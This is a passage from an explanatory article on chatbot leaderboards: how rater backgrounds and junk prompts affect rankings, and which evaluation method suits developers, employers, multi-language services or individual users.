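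Some prompts, though, are not real tasks. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", a well-known test of chatbots.

Correcting for raters' backgrounds may also leave a clear favourite in first place, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead in both HUMAINE and the 2025 Arena votes suggests. Chatbots a few points apart are more likely to swap places.

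### Which remedy suits which use?

A recruited panel with modest reweighting is the best check for a developer about to release a chatbot to a whole country, because many of the people the chatbot will serve never visit an arena. The developer should record panelists' education and experience with AI as well as their age, since reweighting can't correct for unrecorded traits. For political answers, the developer should also record panelists' positions on the issues, as in the studies of balanced approval.

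An employer has a smaller target population, its own staff, and can ask them directly. It could use a method such as Prompt-to-Leaderboard to find the chatbots that suit its staff's questions. Frick and colleagues found that 100 to 250 prompts were enough to approximate the ranking for a whole category, and those prompts don't need votes. The staff could then compare the best two or three chatbots without seeing the chatbots' names.

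A service that offers several chatbots to people in many languages has more use for a robust lottery, because the service can keep the whole shortlist available. Someone choosing only for themselves would gain little from a ranking adjusted for their age or nationality. They can easily tell a good chatbot to skip the tables and emoji, and a few blind comparisons on their own questions would help them choose between the leading chatbots.
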